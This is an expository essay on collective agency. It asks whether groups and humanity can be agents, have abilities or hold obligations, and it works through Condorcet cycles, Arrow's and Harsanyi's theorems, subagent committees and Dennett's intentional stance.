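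Two historians writing a book together could meet this standard, at least while they work on it. If one thinks the king was murdered and the other thinks he died of fever, they have to settle the matter or agree that the evidence is unclear. What they decide in chapter two then limits what they can say in chapter nine. Two people painting a house together would not need to resolve that disagreement to do their work.

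The historians remain an agent even if they publish a contradiction by mistake, because their commitment is what counts. List and Pettit also describe groups that aim at similar consistency, but they concentrate on the procedures that produce it. Any group that meets Rovane's conditions is an agent, because she designed them to define what an agent is, whereas a group can meet Bratman's conditions without being one.

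In *Abilities and Obligations*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins uses Rovane's test to decide which groups are not agents. She leaves open whether members must make the commitment jointly, in Gilbert's sense, or can each make it separately. Humanity fails the test either way, because its members hold incompatible beliefs about God, the age of the Earth and who owns Kashmir, and they have not committed to working these into a single view.

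Humanity would probably fail an easier test too. In *Collective Responsibility and International Relations*, Collins requires only that a group have its own way of making decisions. Its members must be at least tacitly committed to abide by the results, the method must depend on what they do but differ from how any one of them decides alone, and members must carry out the decisions on the group's behalf. For example, a teacher who doubts evolution may teach it because the state has put it in the curriculum, so one can't fully explain his lesson without mentioning the state. By this test, five friends at the beach who talk until they agree on lunch can be an agent. "The affluent" and "the West" cannot, because they have no such method, and neither does humanity.

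### A logic of people helping each other

The computer scientist Nicolas Troquard (2025), in *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency*, starts from the help that members give one another. He wanted to improve on earlier logics of action, which gave strange results about who had done something. In some of them, if three people lift a piano, then so does every larger group that includes them, even if the others did nothing. In others, a larger group never counts as doing what a smaller group within it does, so if part of a gang brings about a robbery, the whole gang does not.

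Troquard writes E for bringing something about and A for trying to. Agent i successfully assists agent j in achieving an outcome φ when:

E_i(A_j φ → φ) and A_j φ

In words, i makes it the case that the outcome happens if j tries, and j does try. A "cohesion network" is a diagram with arrows from helpers to those they help. Each end of an arrow is one or more members, but never the whole group, and every member must appear somewhere in the diagram. The group brings about the outcome if every arrow in at least one permitted network stands for real, successful assistance. Whoever applies the logic chooses which networks to permit.

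In the piano example, Troquard draws an arrow from each of the three lifters to the other two. The three lift the piano together if all of them try, and each sees to it that the piano goes up if the other two try.

His example of failure comes from the comic strip *Peanuts*, in which Lucy offers to hold a football for Charlie Brown to kick and then pulls it away. Lucy doesn't make it true that Charlie Brown will kick the ball if he tries. Wanting to help is not enough to make this true. In a strip from November 1952, the kick fails because Lucy holds the ball too tightly.

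Like Bratman, Troquard describes shared action. He can translate every statement about a group into statements about what individuals do and try to do. The members need not be aware of a collective goal, but somebody has to be trying for the outcome. If no hunter in New Zealand was trying to exterminate the moa, then in his logic no group of hunters cohesively exterminated them. For humanity to qualify, every human must also appear in the network, so a single hermit who neither helps nor tries would disqualify it.

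### What humanity is able to do

Humanity is not an agent on any of these accounts, but people still say that it can do things, such as make the Earth uninhabitable. Collins thinks this is literally true.

She uses "ability" in a narrow sense, for capacities whose use depends on intentions. Speaking English is an ability in this sense. Understanding English isn't, because people can't choose not to understand a sentence they hear, and neither is a vase's disposition to break when it falls. Groups can have such abilities without being agents. If one woman can play the piano and another the flute, they have the ability to play a duet, even if they have never met.

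Collins gives three reasons for thinking that humanity has the ability to ruin the planet, and says they support the claim without strictly proving it.

The outcome depends on how people's acts are related. A holidaymaker can pollute by flying only because other people sell tickets, refine fuel and fly planes. Adding up what each person could do alone would leave out this dependence.

Different acts could also produce the same outcome. If one person can no longer afford to fly and another learns to cut down trees, humanity is still as able to destroy the planet as before, though the abilities of individuals have changed.

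Finally, Collins argues that the group's ability gives a more unified explanation of the outcome. This seems a weaker reason for talking about the group than the other two. Her example is that market participants are able to standardize the price of milk, but an economist would learn little from that and would rather know that buyers leave expensive sellers for cheap ones.

Someone might object that the volcano Krakatoa is "able" to erupt in the same sense. Collins replies that it matters whether anyone's agency brought about the outcome. A path through a forest may be a gap where no trees happened to grow, or thousands of people may have worn it by walking there over the years. None of them could have made the path alone, and they never coordinated, but their choices explain why it exists.

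On her definition, a non-agentive group can produce an outcome if each member is able to play a part in some pattern of behaviour that would robustly secure it, meaning that the outcome would still happen if circumstances were a little different. Fifty philosophers at a conference cannot all hit the bull's eye tonight in this sense, because even if they once managed it by luck, at least one of them would nearly always miss.

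A group can have the ability to do something even if it is unlikely to do it. For example, humanity is able to have everyone who can touch their nose do so at four o'clock next Tuesday, though there is no chance that it will. Collins thinks this way of understanding ability is politically useful, because it stops people from claiming they can't do something when they merely don't want to.

Felix Pinkert sets a stricter condition. He requires that there be one obvious plan and that everyone believe her own part in it is necessary. Wringe, in *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'*, agrees with Collins that this is too strict. He imagines rescuers who save a drowning crew one person at a time, though at the start they don't believe they can save everyone. If they would also have succeeded in slightly different conditions, it seems wrong to say they weren't able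 to save everyone. And if obligations depended on such beliefs, people could escape their obligations by making each other pessimistic.

Collins's definition makes it easy for a group to have an ability. Suppose two journalists each know of a different scandal, and publishing both would bring down the government. A group made up of these two and a third journalist who knows nothing can also bring it down, since her part is to stay out of the way. By the same reasoning, humanity can bring down the government, and Collins accepts this. The claim that humanity is able to warm the planet is therefore compatible with Malm and Hornborg's view that a few owners of steam engines began the warming.

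### Can humanity have obligations?

Most philosophers who think that non-agentive groups have abilities also think that they have obligations. Collins breaks with them, and her argument is short:

1. Non-agentive groups cannot make decisions.
2. Only something that can make decisions can have an obligation.
3. So non-agentive groups, including humanity, have no obligations.

She defends the first premise by considering how such a group might seem to decide. If every human being decided to aim at halting climate change, each person would control only her own decision, and "humanity decided" would explain less than "everyone decided". A majority's decision would count as the group's only if the group had a rule to that effect, and a group with such a rule would already have the commitment that makes it an agent. Even if people changed their minds while debating on an internet forum, each would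 still be deciding only for herself.

Conditional promises are a stronger case. David Velleman points out that if one person says "I'll go for a walk if you will" and the other says "Then I will", neither statement settles anything alone, so the two people together settle what both will do. Collins compares this with a driver who decides to turn left if the car in front does. Both drivers' decisions cause him to turn, but the drivers have not made a group decision. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Velleman's walkers speak to each other and the drivers don't. Collins adds, more convincingly, that an exchange of remarks can cause people's behaviour without itself being a decision. Even if such an exchange were a group decision, humanity couldn't make one this way, because eight billion people can't all have that conversation.

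The premise is hard to deny, partly because of how Collins defines her terms. Whenever a group finds a way of making decisions, she can say it has become an agent. The dispute is therefore mostly about the second premise.

Her case for it begins with the observation that people make demands of adults, companies and states, and feel wronged if these ignore them, but make no demands of volcanoes or babies. An obligation is supposed to guide action, and it can guide only something that makes decisions. Babies don't have obligations with a permanent excuse, because someone with an excuse still owes something. A man who misses his friend's funeral because his train was cancelled still owes the family some word of regret, while a baby who screams through the service owes them nothing.

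Wringe argues that an obligation can belong to one party and be addressed to another. For example, small children at the theatre ought not to make a lot of noise, but we address this to their parents. In 1945, the German people arguably had a responsibility to bring members of the Nazi regime to justice, though no German body could do so. He thinks individual Germans then had obligations to help build a state with proper courts. Humanity's obligation to end poverty would similarly give individuals obligations to organize.

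Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, objects that Wringe conflates two duties. Parents may have a duty to teach their children to behave, but that is the parents' own duty, and nobody can have a duty that someone else do something. Her reply seems right about the theatre. It also raises the question of what humanity's obligation adds if individuals' obligations already cover what everyone should do. Wringe argues in *Collective Obligations* that group obligations explain why the individuals have theirs. But the suffering that people could prevent by organizing seems to explain this just as well.

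The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith agrees with Collins that humanity has no obligations, but for a different reason. Her argument, as Wringe presents it, depends on the principle that "ought" implies "can". Someone locked in a bathroom has no obligation to attend a demonstration, because she can't get there. In this sense, "can" means that a person is able to try and would probably succeed. Only an agent can try, and humanity isn't an agent, so it can't do what its supposed obligations require.

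Wringe answers with the example of a sinking boat. If enough of the strong swimmers jump out and swim to the nearby shore, the crew can bring the others in safely. There is no time to meet, and no single swimmer can save the boat by jumping. If they all stay aboard and the others drown, "We couldn't have saved them" is a terrible excuse. This is a good reply to Lawford-Smith, but Collins can accept it, since she already thinks such groups have abilities. She can say that the group made no decision and that each swimmer ought to have jumped.

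Each swimmer could truthfully say that the others showed no sign of moving and that her jump alone would have changed nothing. If this excuses all of them, then nobody did wrong even though people drowned needlessly.

Schwenkenbecher fills the gap with joint duties, which individuals hold together although the group itself holds none. In her example, five strangers come across a car crash. Two warn other drivers, one calls an ambulance, and two pull the driver out and give first aid. None of them could save him alone, but they can form a common aim and see that the others are doing their share. Each has a duty to contribute until she has reason to think the others won't, and she must first make a reasonable effort to persuade them. One swimmer's failure to act therefore doesn't by itself excuse the others.

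If each person says only "I will if you will", everybody could wait for somebody else to start. Schwenkenbecher borrows a solution from the political philosopher Robert Goodin. Each person should also be willing to go first, provided that the others will follow.

Schwenkenbecher doesn't think all humans can have a joint duty, because they can't form a common aim or find out whether the others are contributing. Large groups can still act jointly. Five million people who cut their emissions as part of a campaign, counting on each other, are acting jointly, whereas the same cuts made separately are only a sum of individual acts. She admits that her point about humanity is empirical, so it could in principle stop being true.

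Collins adds that a joint duty on that scale couldn't guide anyone. If aliens ordered humanity through a giant loudspeaker to halt climate change, a listener wouldn't know what she in particular should do. The argument is convincing about climate change, but it depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the number of people. If the aliens had told everyone to touch their noses on Tuesday, each listener would know what to do. So Collins's argument leaves some room for global joint duties, if the task were simple enough and everyone had heard about it.

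In *What Can We Do?*, Wringe (2025) has since argued that people can appropriately feel a kind of collective regret when they could have formed a group that would have prevented some harm, even if no existing agent could have prevented it. He takes this regret as a sign that the unorganized group had an obligation. But people can appropriately feel regret without having broken an obligation. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own, and who would rightly feel terrible about it. Each person can also regret their own failure to do more to organize.

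Collins and Lawford-Smith would replace humanity's obligations with such individual duties to organize. A person can say that she is willing to act if others are, or join those who have started. Schwenkenbecher points out that the person can't have a duty to make sure the new group then does the right thing. Once the group exists, it may decide something she opposed.

### Power without a decision

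Collins's definition of ability doesn't require a group to have objectives, unlike Russell's definition of power, and it fits the extinction of the moa well. Each adult settler was able to hunt or gather eggs. The outcome was also robust, since the moa died out in Tomlinson's simulations under all but the strictest limits on hunting. In Collins's sense, the settlers were therefore able to exterminate the moa, although they were not an agent. Cyanobacteria had no such ability when they filled the air with oxygen, because their cells had no intentions.

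The settlers were arguably able to spare the moa as well. Each could have hunted far less and left large areas alone, and Collins doesn't require people to know what their combined behaviour would achieve. But they had no way to choose between the two outcomes as a group. Humans today are in much the same position with gorillas, which they could wipe out or let multiply.

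## Groups with coherent preferences

Decision theorists judge whether a group is an agent by its choices, regardless of the procedures or promises behind them. By their criterion, a group is one agent to the extent that a single utility function represents its choices. A group that fully meets this criterion always takes the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

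John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s when such a function exists. *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses their result to introduce "coherence theorems", which derive utility maximization from conditions on preferences. A "lottery" here is any option with an uncertain outcome, and there are four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them.
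- Transitivity: a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: a chooser who prefers A to B also prefers a 50 per cent chance of A to a 50 per cent chance of B, if the other 50 per cent brings the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage.

Anyone who meets all four behaves as if maximizing expected utility. Groups can break the conditions even when every member meets them.

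### A town that pays to go in circles

Suppose a town owns a building that it can use as an archive (A), baths (B) or a cinema (C). Its voters form three blocs of equal size:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc 1 | archive | baths | cinema |
| Bloc 2 | baths | cinema | archive |
| Bloc 3 | cinema | archive | baths |

Two of the three voting blocs prefer the archive to the baths, two prefer the baths to the cinema, and two prefer the cinema to the archive. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences are circular. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in 1785.

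A builder who knows about it can live off the town. The building is now an archive, and he charges 1 million for each conversion.

1. He offers to turn the archive into a cinema. Blocs 2 and 3 vote yes, and the town pays 1 million.
2. He offers to turn the cinema into baths. Blocs 1 and 2 vote yes, and the town pays 1 million.
3. He offers to turn the baths back into an archive. Blocs 1 and 3 vote yes, and the town pays 1 million.

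The town has its archive again but is 3 million poorer. It will lose another 3 million in every further round of what philosophers call a money pump.

This works even if the voters are careful. Suppose each bloc values its first choice at 2 million, its second at 1 million and its third at nothing, and the blocs share the builder's fee equally. In each vote, two blocs each gain 1 million in value for a third of a million in tax, while the other bloc loses 2 million. After a full round of votes, they have the same building as before, and each bloc has paid 1 million.

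A real town would probably notice by the second round and refuse to reopen the question for ten years. That would stop the losses, but it wouldn't give the town a preference. If the council votes first between the archive and the baths, and then between the winner and the cinema, the cinema wins. Either of the others would win if it came last, so the result depends on the agenda, as it did with the three judges.

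Cycles need not be common. If three voters each rank three options at random, without ties, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations produce one. Real voters often disagree in a more orderly way than random rankings would.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other ways of combining rankings have problems too. His theorem, in the form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), applies whenever there are more than two options. No method of turning the members' rankings into a group ranking can then meet all of these conditions:

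- Unrestricted domain: the method works for every possible combination of members' rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose preferences always become the group's.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two.

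The theorem implies that no method can guarantee a ranking in every case without breaking another condition, but some groups' preferences still form a ranking rather than a cycle. Suppose the town has chosen the baths and must decide whether to heat them to 24, 27 or 30 degrees. If everyone has a favourite temperature and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it, the voters' preferences are "single-peaked". Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of such voters always yields a ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top.

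The economist James Buchanan objected that Arrow had no reason to expect a group to have the kind of preference ordering that a rational individual has. This is a reasonable defence of democracy, since a town can govern itself decently without being a rational individual. But it doesn't help anyone who wants to count the town as one agent, because the decision-theoretic criterion requires such an ordering.

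One could also weaken the ordering condition by requiring the group's strict preferences, but not its ties, to be transitive. Allan Gibbard showed that any method that meets this weaker condition and Arrow's other conditions produces what he called a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the old Polish parliament, where a single deputy could block a decision. In such an oligarchy, some set of members gets its way when they all agree, and any one of them can prevent the group from preferring what she opposes. If the set includes everybody, the group acts only by unanimous consent.

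### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Arrow's methods use only rankings, so they can't distinguish a voter who slightly prefers the baths from one who would move house to be near them. Preferences between gambles can show how strongly a voter prefers one option to another. Someone who would rather have her second choice for certain than a 90 per cent chance of her first and a 10 per cent chance of her third must think her second choice nearly as good as her first.

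In 1955 John Harsanyi used this extra information to prove a more encouraging theorem. He assumed that every member meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. The group's utility W must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c

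Under these assumptions alone, the weights may be negative, so the group could count someone's pleasure as a loss. Pivato gives conditions that restrict the weights further in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. No weight is negative if the group finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever all its members do. Every weight is positive if, in addition, the group strictly prefers a lottery whenever at least one member does and no member prefers the alternative. If each member has a preference between some two lotteries to which everyone else is indifferent, the weights are fixed apart from a common scaling factor.

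The proof starts from the condition that the group is indifferent whenever all its members are. W can then depend only on each member's expected utility. A coin toss between two options gives each member the average of her utilities from them. Because the group also follows expected utility theory, W for the coin toss must be the average of W for the two options. W therefore preserves averages, so it must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant.

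With equal weights, the town's archive, baths and cinema each score 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. A town that maximized W would be indifferent between them and wouldn't pay the builder anything. If the swimmers in Bloc 2 valued the baths at 4 instead of 2, the baths would score 5, and the town would pay for one conversion and then stop.

A group that slightly violates the unanimity conditions still has a utility close to a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Nascimento (2025) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if the violations are no larger than some small amount, the difference is at most half that amount.

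People often read Harsanyi's theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) quote Amartya Sen's complaint that the theorem has no independent concept of individual utility that could be summed to give social welfare. The utilities in the theorem only represent preferences. If we multiply Ann's utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten, W stays the same, so the formula doesn't measure how well off she is.

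Harsanyi assumes that the group has coherent preferences, and for group agency this assumption matters more than Sen's complaint. He shows what a group agent's goal must look like if it respects unanimous wishes, but not that any particular crowd has such a goal.

### Two kings who both want a war

The members of Harsanyi's group can want different things, but they agree about the probabilities. Combining preferences is much harder when members also disagree about the facts.

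Suppose two kings are quarrelling over a province, and each is 90 per cent sure that he would win a war. Victory is worth 10 to either king, defeat −12, and peace 0. Each expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12 = 7.8 from fighting, so both prefer war. But one of them will lose, so their utilities will add up to 10 − 12 = −2 whoever wins. A group agent that gave the kings equal weight would therefore choose peace whatever it believed about their armies, overruling their unanimous preference for war.

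Suppose the group instead tried to respect every unanimous preference by adding up the kings' own expected utilities. Writing N for the northern king and S for the southern one, each possible outcome of the war would contribute this much to the total:

- If the north wins: 0.9u_N + 0.1u_S
- If the south wins: 0.1u_N + 0.9u_S

The northern king would count nine times as much as his rival if the north won, and a ninth as much if the south won. No single utility function can weight the kings this way, because its weights have to stay the same whoever wins. Changing the kings' starting weights doesn't help unless one of them gets no weight at all.

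Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved a general result of this kind in 1979. A method that combines members' probabilities separately from their utilities can't always respect unanimous preferences unless one member is a dictator. Philippe Mongin showed in the 1990s that the difficulty arises even within a single group, if its members differ enough in both beliefs and values, so it doesn't depend on requiring a method that works for every possible group.

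One response is that the kings' agreement shouldn't count, because they want war for incompatible reasons. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that a group must respect its members' unanimous preferences only when the members agree on the relevant probabilities. The group can then average its members' beliefs and add up their utilities without contradiction, and can choose peace.

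By contrast, Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, lets the weights change. Members in effect bet their influence on their predictions, and those whose predictions are right gain more. Both kings would accept this in advance, since each expects to be right. But the group then has no fixed goal, because its goal next year depends on whose predictions were right this year.

### Committees and markets

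John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a group can avoid being exploited without having a single utility function. He imagines a committee that changes its pizza only by unanimous consent. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, and each would veto losing the topping she likes, so they keep whichever they have. Nobody can exploit the committee by getting it to swap toppings and then swap back, but it has no preference between the two. It isn't indifferent either, because an indifferent committee would be willing to swap back and forth for free.

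Wentworth shows that any set of preferences without cycles matches those of some committee of this kind, provided the number of options is finite. He calls the members "subagents" because each has a utility function and the whole does not. The idea may also describe a single person with competing wants.

Markets are Wentworth's main real example. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* describes two traders, Alice and Bob, who exchange peppers and mushrooms. Alice spends two-thirds of her wealth on peppers and the rest on mushrooms, Bob does the reverse, and together they own 100 of each. A pepper trades for about 1.7 mushrooms if Alice has 90 per cent of the wealth, but for about 0.6 if Bob does. Because the market makes different trades with the same total holdings, no utility function over those holdings can represent it.

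How wealth is divided depends on history. If a blight doubles the price of peppers, anyone with a large stock of them gets richer, and the market's later choices will reflect that person's tastes more. Yet it may be impossible to pump money out of the market, because Alice and Bob each refuse any trade that makes them worse off.

### A contract about pizza

Wentworth later changed his mind. Nate Soares, another researcher, had pointed out that a group can waste resources by refusing good trades as well as by accepting bad ones. Suppose a market refuses to trade a mushroom for a pepper, and also refuses to trade a pepper for two mushrooms. Nobody can exploit it, but accepting both trades would have left it with an extra mushroom.

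Wentworth and David Lorell develop the argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), using themselves as the committee. Both think cheese is the worst pizza and sausage the best. They give the toppings in between these utilities:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

From time to time somebody offers John and David a different pizza, and they switch only if neither objects. John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. So they sometimes end up with mushroom when they could have had pepperoni, which both prefer.

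No utility function fits these choices. The men have no joint preference between mushroom and anchovy, so those toppings would need the same utility, and so would anchovy and pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility, but both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

John and David can do better if each gives up a veto. Suppose that over a year John's veto blocks 20 switches from mushroom to anchovy, and David's blocks 40 from anchovy to pepperoni. Ignoring knock-on effects, if they gave up both vetoes, they would have 20 fewer mushroom pizzas, 20 fewer anchovy and 40 more pepperoni. John would gain 60, but David would gain nothing, so he would have no reason to agree.

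So they sign a contract in which John gives up his veto, and they toss a coin at signing to decide whether David gives up his. On average, 20 mushroom pizzas become anchovy and 20 anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The amount of anchovy stays the same, and in effect 20 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni. Each man can expect to gain 20.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that members have a reason to keep signing such contracts until none of these gaps remain. A single utility function then represents the group. They present this as an intuitive argument and leave a rigorous proof to others.

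They also challenge economists, most of whom deny that a real market behaves like one utility maximizer. If the traders are missing out on gains, somebody could get rich by arranging the contracts. A plausible answer is that arranging them costs too much. Two friends can quickly agree about pizza, but a contract among a million traders would have to cover situations none of them has thought of.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who has proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems safer, replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that the argument covers only one way of making decisions. John and David look at each offer by itself and refuse it if either would lose. Members who know that an offer of anchovy will lead to an offer of pepperoni could accept the first to get the second, without ever deciding whether anchovy is better than mushroom. Gaps in a group's preferences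 therefore don't have to leave it worse off if it plans ahead, though planning is harder when nobody knows which offers are coming.

A group that can't compare every pair of options can still have coherent preferences. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, extends Harsanyi's result to members and groups with such gaps. The group then has a set of utility functions instead of one, but it still combines its members' utilities in a generalized utilitarian way.

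### Can a weighted sum be fair?

Even when a contract would benefit everyone, a group's members may not want to become a single utility maximizer. Suppose Alice and Bob care only about how much cake they get, and each values every slice equally. If the merged agent gives one person's utility more weight, that person gets all the cake. With equal weights, it doesn't care who gets the cake, so even a tiny difference in baking costs could lead it to give every slice to one of them.

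Defenders of the merger reply that Alice and Bob might both agree to let one of them get all the cake if they don't yet know whose cake will be cheaper. Alice values an even chance of all the cake as much as half of it for certain, and the merged agent can produce more cake by sending it wherever it costs less. But once Bob learns that he will get none, he has good reason to back out. He also had a reason to lie about the cost of supplying him.

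Many people would rather toss a coin for the cake than hand it to Alice or to Bob. A utility maximizer can't have this preference. If it is indifferent between giving the cake to Alice and giving it to Bob, the independence condition requires it to value the coin toss the same as either. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant therefore argues that the outcome of a bargain need not satisfy independence.

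Richard Ngo, whose second species argument treats humanity as a competitor of AI, builds on Garrabrant's work. In *Coalitional agency*, he suggests treating an agent as a coalition of goals that bargain with each other and keep their agreements. He thinks of himself this way, since he respects the wishes of his younger selves, and he extends the idea to companies and countries. The United States began as a coalition of states and still weighs their rights against the benefits of central power. On this account, a group can be an agent without settling on one fixed set of weights, as long as its members keep their agreements. Ngo calls the idea speculative and admits it is unclear what would make agreements within a mind binding when nobody outside can enforce them.

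Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), argues that researchers lack the mathematics for agents made of other agents. He wants a theory that represents a company and its employees as the same kind of mathematical object, gives both beliefs and goals, and allows conflict between the levels. For example, a company may want its staff to be more loyal than they want to be. A higher-level agent can also be weaker than its members, as a university's Tea Appreciation Society presumably is. Kulveit compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers knew a lot about strategy but had no common theory.

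In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) offer one piece of such a theory. They represent an agent's goals as probabilities over outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it favours. The agent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of that outcome's probability. To form a group, they raise each member's probabilities to the power of that member's weight, multiply the results together, and rescale them to add up to 1. They then ask whether each member does better, by its own standards, under the group's probabilities than under its own.

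Suppose two friends are choosing dinner. She gives pizza a probability of 80 per cent, sushi 19 and curry 1, while he gives pizza 80, curry 19 and sushi 1. With equal weights, the combined agent gives pizza about 90 per cent and the others about 5 each. Each friend's expected utility rises from −0.54 to −0.51, because each accepts a smaller chance of their second choice in return for a larger chance of pizza.

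Lee and his co-authors prove that two members with different probabilities can't both benefit in this way when there are only two outcomes. The combined probability always lies between theirs, so at least one of them gets less of what she favours. With three or more outcomes, all members can benefit, though for some sets of members no choice of weights works. Averaging the probabilities never works, because that amounts to picking a dictator at random. Lee and his co-authors designed the theory for competing tendencies inside neural networks. Applied to people, it suggests that groups hold together more easily when they have something to agree on besides the question that divides them.

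### Do individual people pass?

People are agents despite their inconsistent preferences, so requiring perfect coherence of groups would be too strict. A man may buy cigarettes and nicotine patches in the same week. In a 1969 experiment, Amos Tversky offered people pairs of gambles. When two gambles had nearly the same chance of winning, some participants consistently chose the one with the larger prize. When the chances were further apart, they chose the safer one. Small steps towards larger prizes therefore led them to a gamble they liked less than the one they started from. Later researchers have argued that most people's choices in such experiments merely vary from one occasion to the next rather than forming cycles, but a fixed utility function doesn't predict that variation either.

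We can judge a group by how much it loses through its contradictory preferences and whether it stops when it notices the loss, rather than requiring perfect coherence. Tversky's participants had cyclic preferences, but they would probably not have paid to trade around the cycle many times. A well-run company does at least as well as most people by this standard, because its accountants look for waste and its rivals profit from any waste the accountants miss.

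A confused person who learns that she has been paying to go in circles can conclude that she made a mistake. The town is worse off in this respect because none of its voters has made one. Each would have reason to vote the same way again, so the town can fix the problem only by changing its rules.

The criterion can also be too easy to meet. If we describe outcomes in enough detail, a utility function can represent any behaviour. The town would count as coherent if it wanted to convert its building every year, and a stone would count as maximizing the time it lies still. We can rule out such functions only if we have an independent idea of what a group cares about, or if a simple function predicts what the group will do next.

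A group can also have coherent preferences without acting on them. Almost everyone on the beach would prefer sunshine to rain, and any weighted sum of their utilities would rank sunshine higher, but the crowd doesn't choose the weather.

### Humanity's choices

Humanity as a whole doesn't sign contracts or hold votes, so it isn't obvious what its choices are. We can treat everything people do as humanity's behaviour and look for a utility function that fits it.

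In the 1940s, people built bombers to destroy German cities and anti-aircraft guns to protect them, and later paid to rebuild what the bombers had hit. A single agent might knock down a house and rebuild it after changing its mind, but it wouldn't pay for the bombs and the guns at the same time. No plausible goal explains what people did as a whole, although each government had a goal that explains much of what it did.

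Nearly everyone may prefer an outcome and still not get it, as with the whalers who would all have been better off leaving enough whales to breed. Wentworth and Lorell's argument implies that people in this position have a reason to make a deal, and sometimes they do. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that had eradicated smallpox by 1980. Almost everybody gained from eradication, so Harsanyi's formula would have favored it under almost any set of positive weights, and humanity behaved on that question much as a single agent would have.

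Most collective choices leave some people worse off, so what humanity prefers depends on how much weight each person's preferences get, and people haven't agreed on any weights. World markets in effect give more weight to people with more money, so a cat owner in Zurich can outbid a hungry family in Chad for the same fish. These weights change whenever the distribution of wealth does, so the world economy, like Alice and Bob's market, has no fixed utility function.

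Contracts could in principle fill the gaps, but billions of people can't negotiate with one another, and future generations can't sign. States can sign treaties, but no court can reliably enforce them against powerful states. An authority that could do so worldwide would come close to what Bostrom calls a singleton.

Humanity's treatment of gorillas is inconsistent in the same way. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, some people pay rangers to protect the forest where gorillas live, and others buy charcoal made from its trees. If one person did both, we would ask her what she was trying to achieve. The donor and the charcoal buyer can each answer that question clearly without having to consider the other's answer.

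## Groups whose behaviour one goal predicts

A utility function is more informative if it lets us predict what a group will do next, as well as fitting what the group has already done. One that only fits past behaviour can be useless, such as one that describes a stone as maximizing the time it lies still. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett uses successful prediction as the test of whether something has beliefs and goals.

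### Dennett's intentional stance

A physicist could in principle use an alarm clock's materials and the laws of nature to predict when it will ring, which Dennett calls the physical stance. Other people take the design stance, which means they assume the clock works as its makers intended and look at the time it is set for. If somebody fills the clock with liquid helium, that assumption fails and only the physical stance can predict what the clock will do.

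For people and animals, we usually take the intentional stance, which goes roughly like this:

1. Treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it has had a chance to learn.
3. Work out what it ought to want.
4. Predict that it will do what best serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

In one of Dennett's examples, a woman answers the phone, confirms that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian who knew only physics could predict this too, but would have to calculate the path of every particle involved, including those in a car the husband narrowly avoids hitting.

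Dennett claims that anything we can predict reliably and in detail this way really has beliefs and desires. *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), a summary of his later book on the subject, extends this to any such system, "whatever its innards". If he is right, consisting of people rather than neurons does not prevent a group from being an agent.

One objection is that the test would count everything as an agent. We could predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it is rational, believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. Dennett answers that this prediction gives us nothing new, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to match.

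Someone might also object that the test makes agency depend on the observer, since the Martian can manage without the intentional stance. Dennett replies that we are free to take the stance or not, but whether it works is an objective fact. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with many different finger movements and tones of voice, and the market will react the same way. A Martian who followed only the particles would predict each order correctly without noticing what the orders had in common.

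The online essay *grokking the intentional stance* suggests we could also require the predictions to hold in situations unlike those already observed. To apply this requirement to a group, we need to say which new situations count and what it means for a single goal to predict the group's response to them.

### Rules that respond to other rules

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give a mathematical criterion in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a group as a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts its behaviour. Unlike Bratman and Gilbert, they don't consider what the members think of each other.

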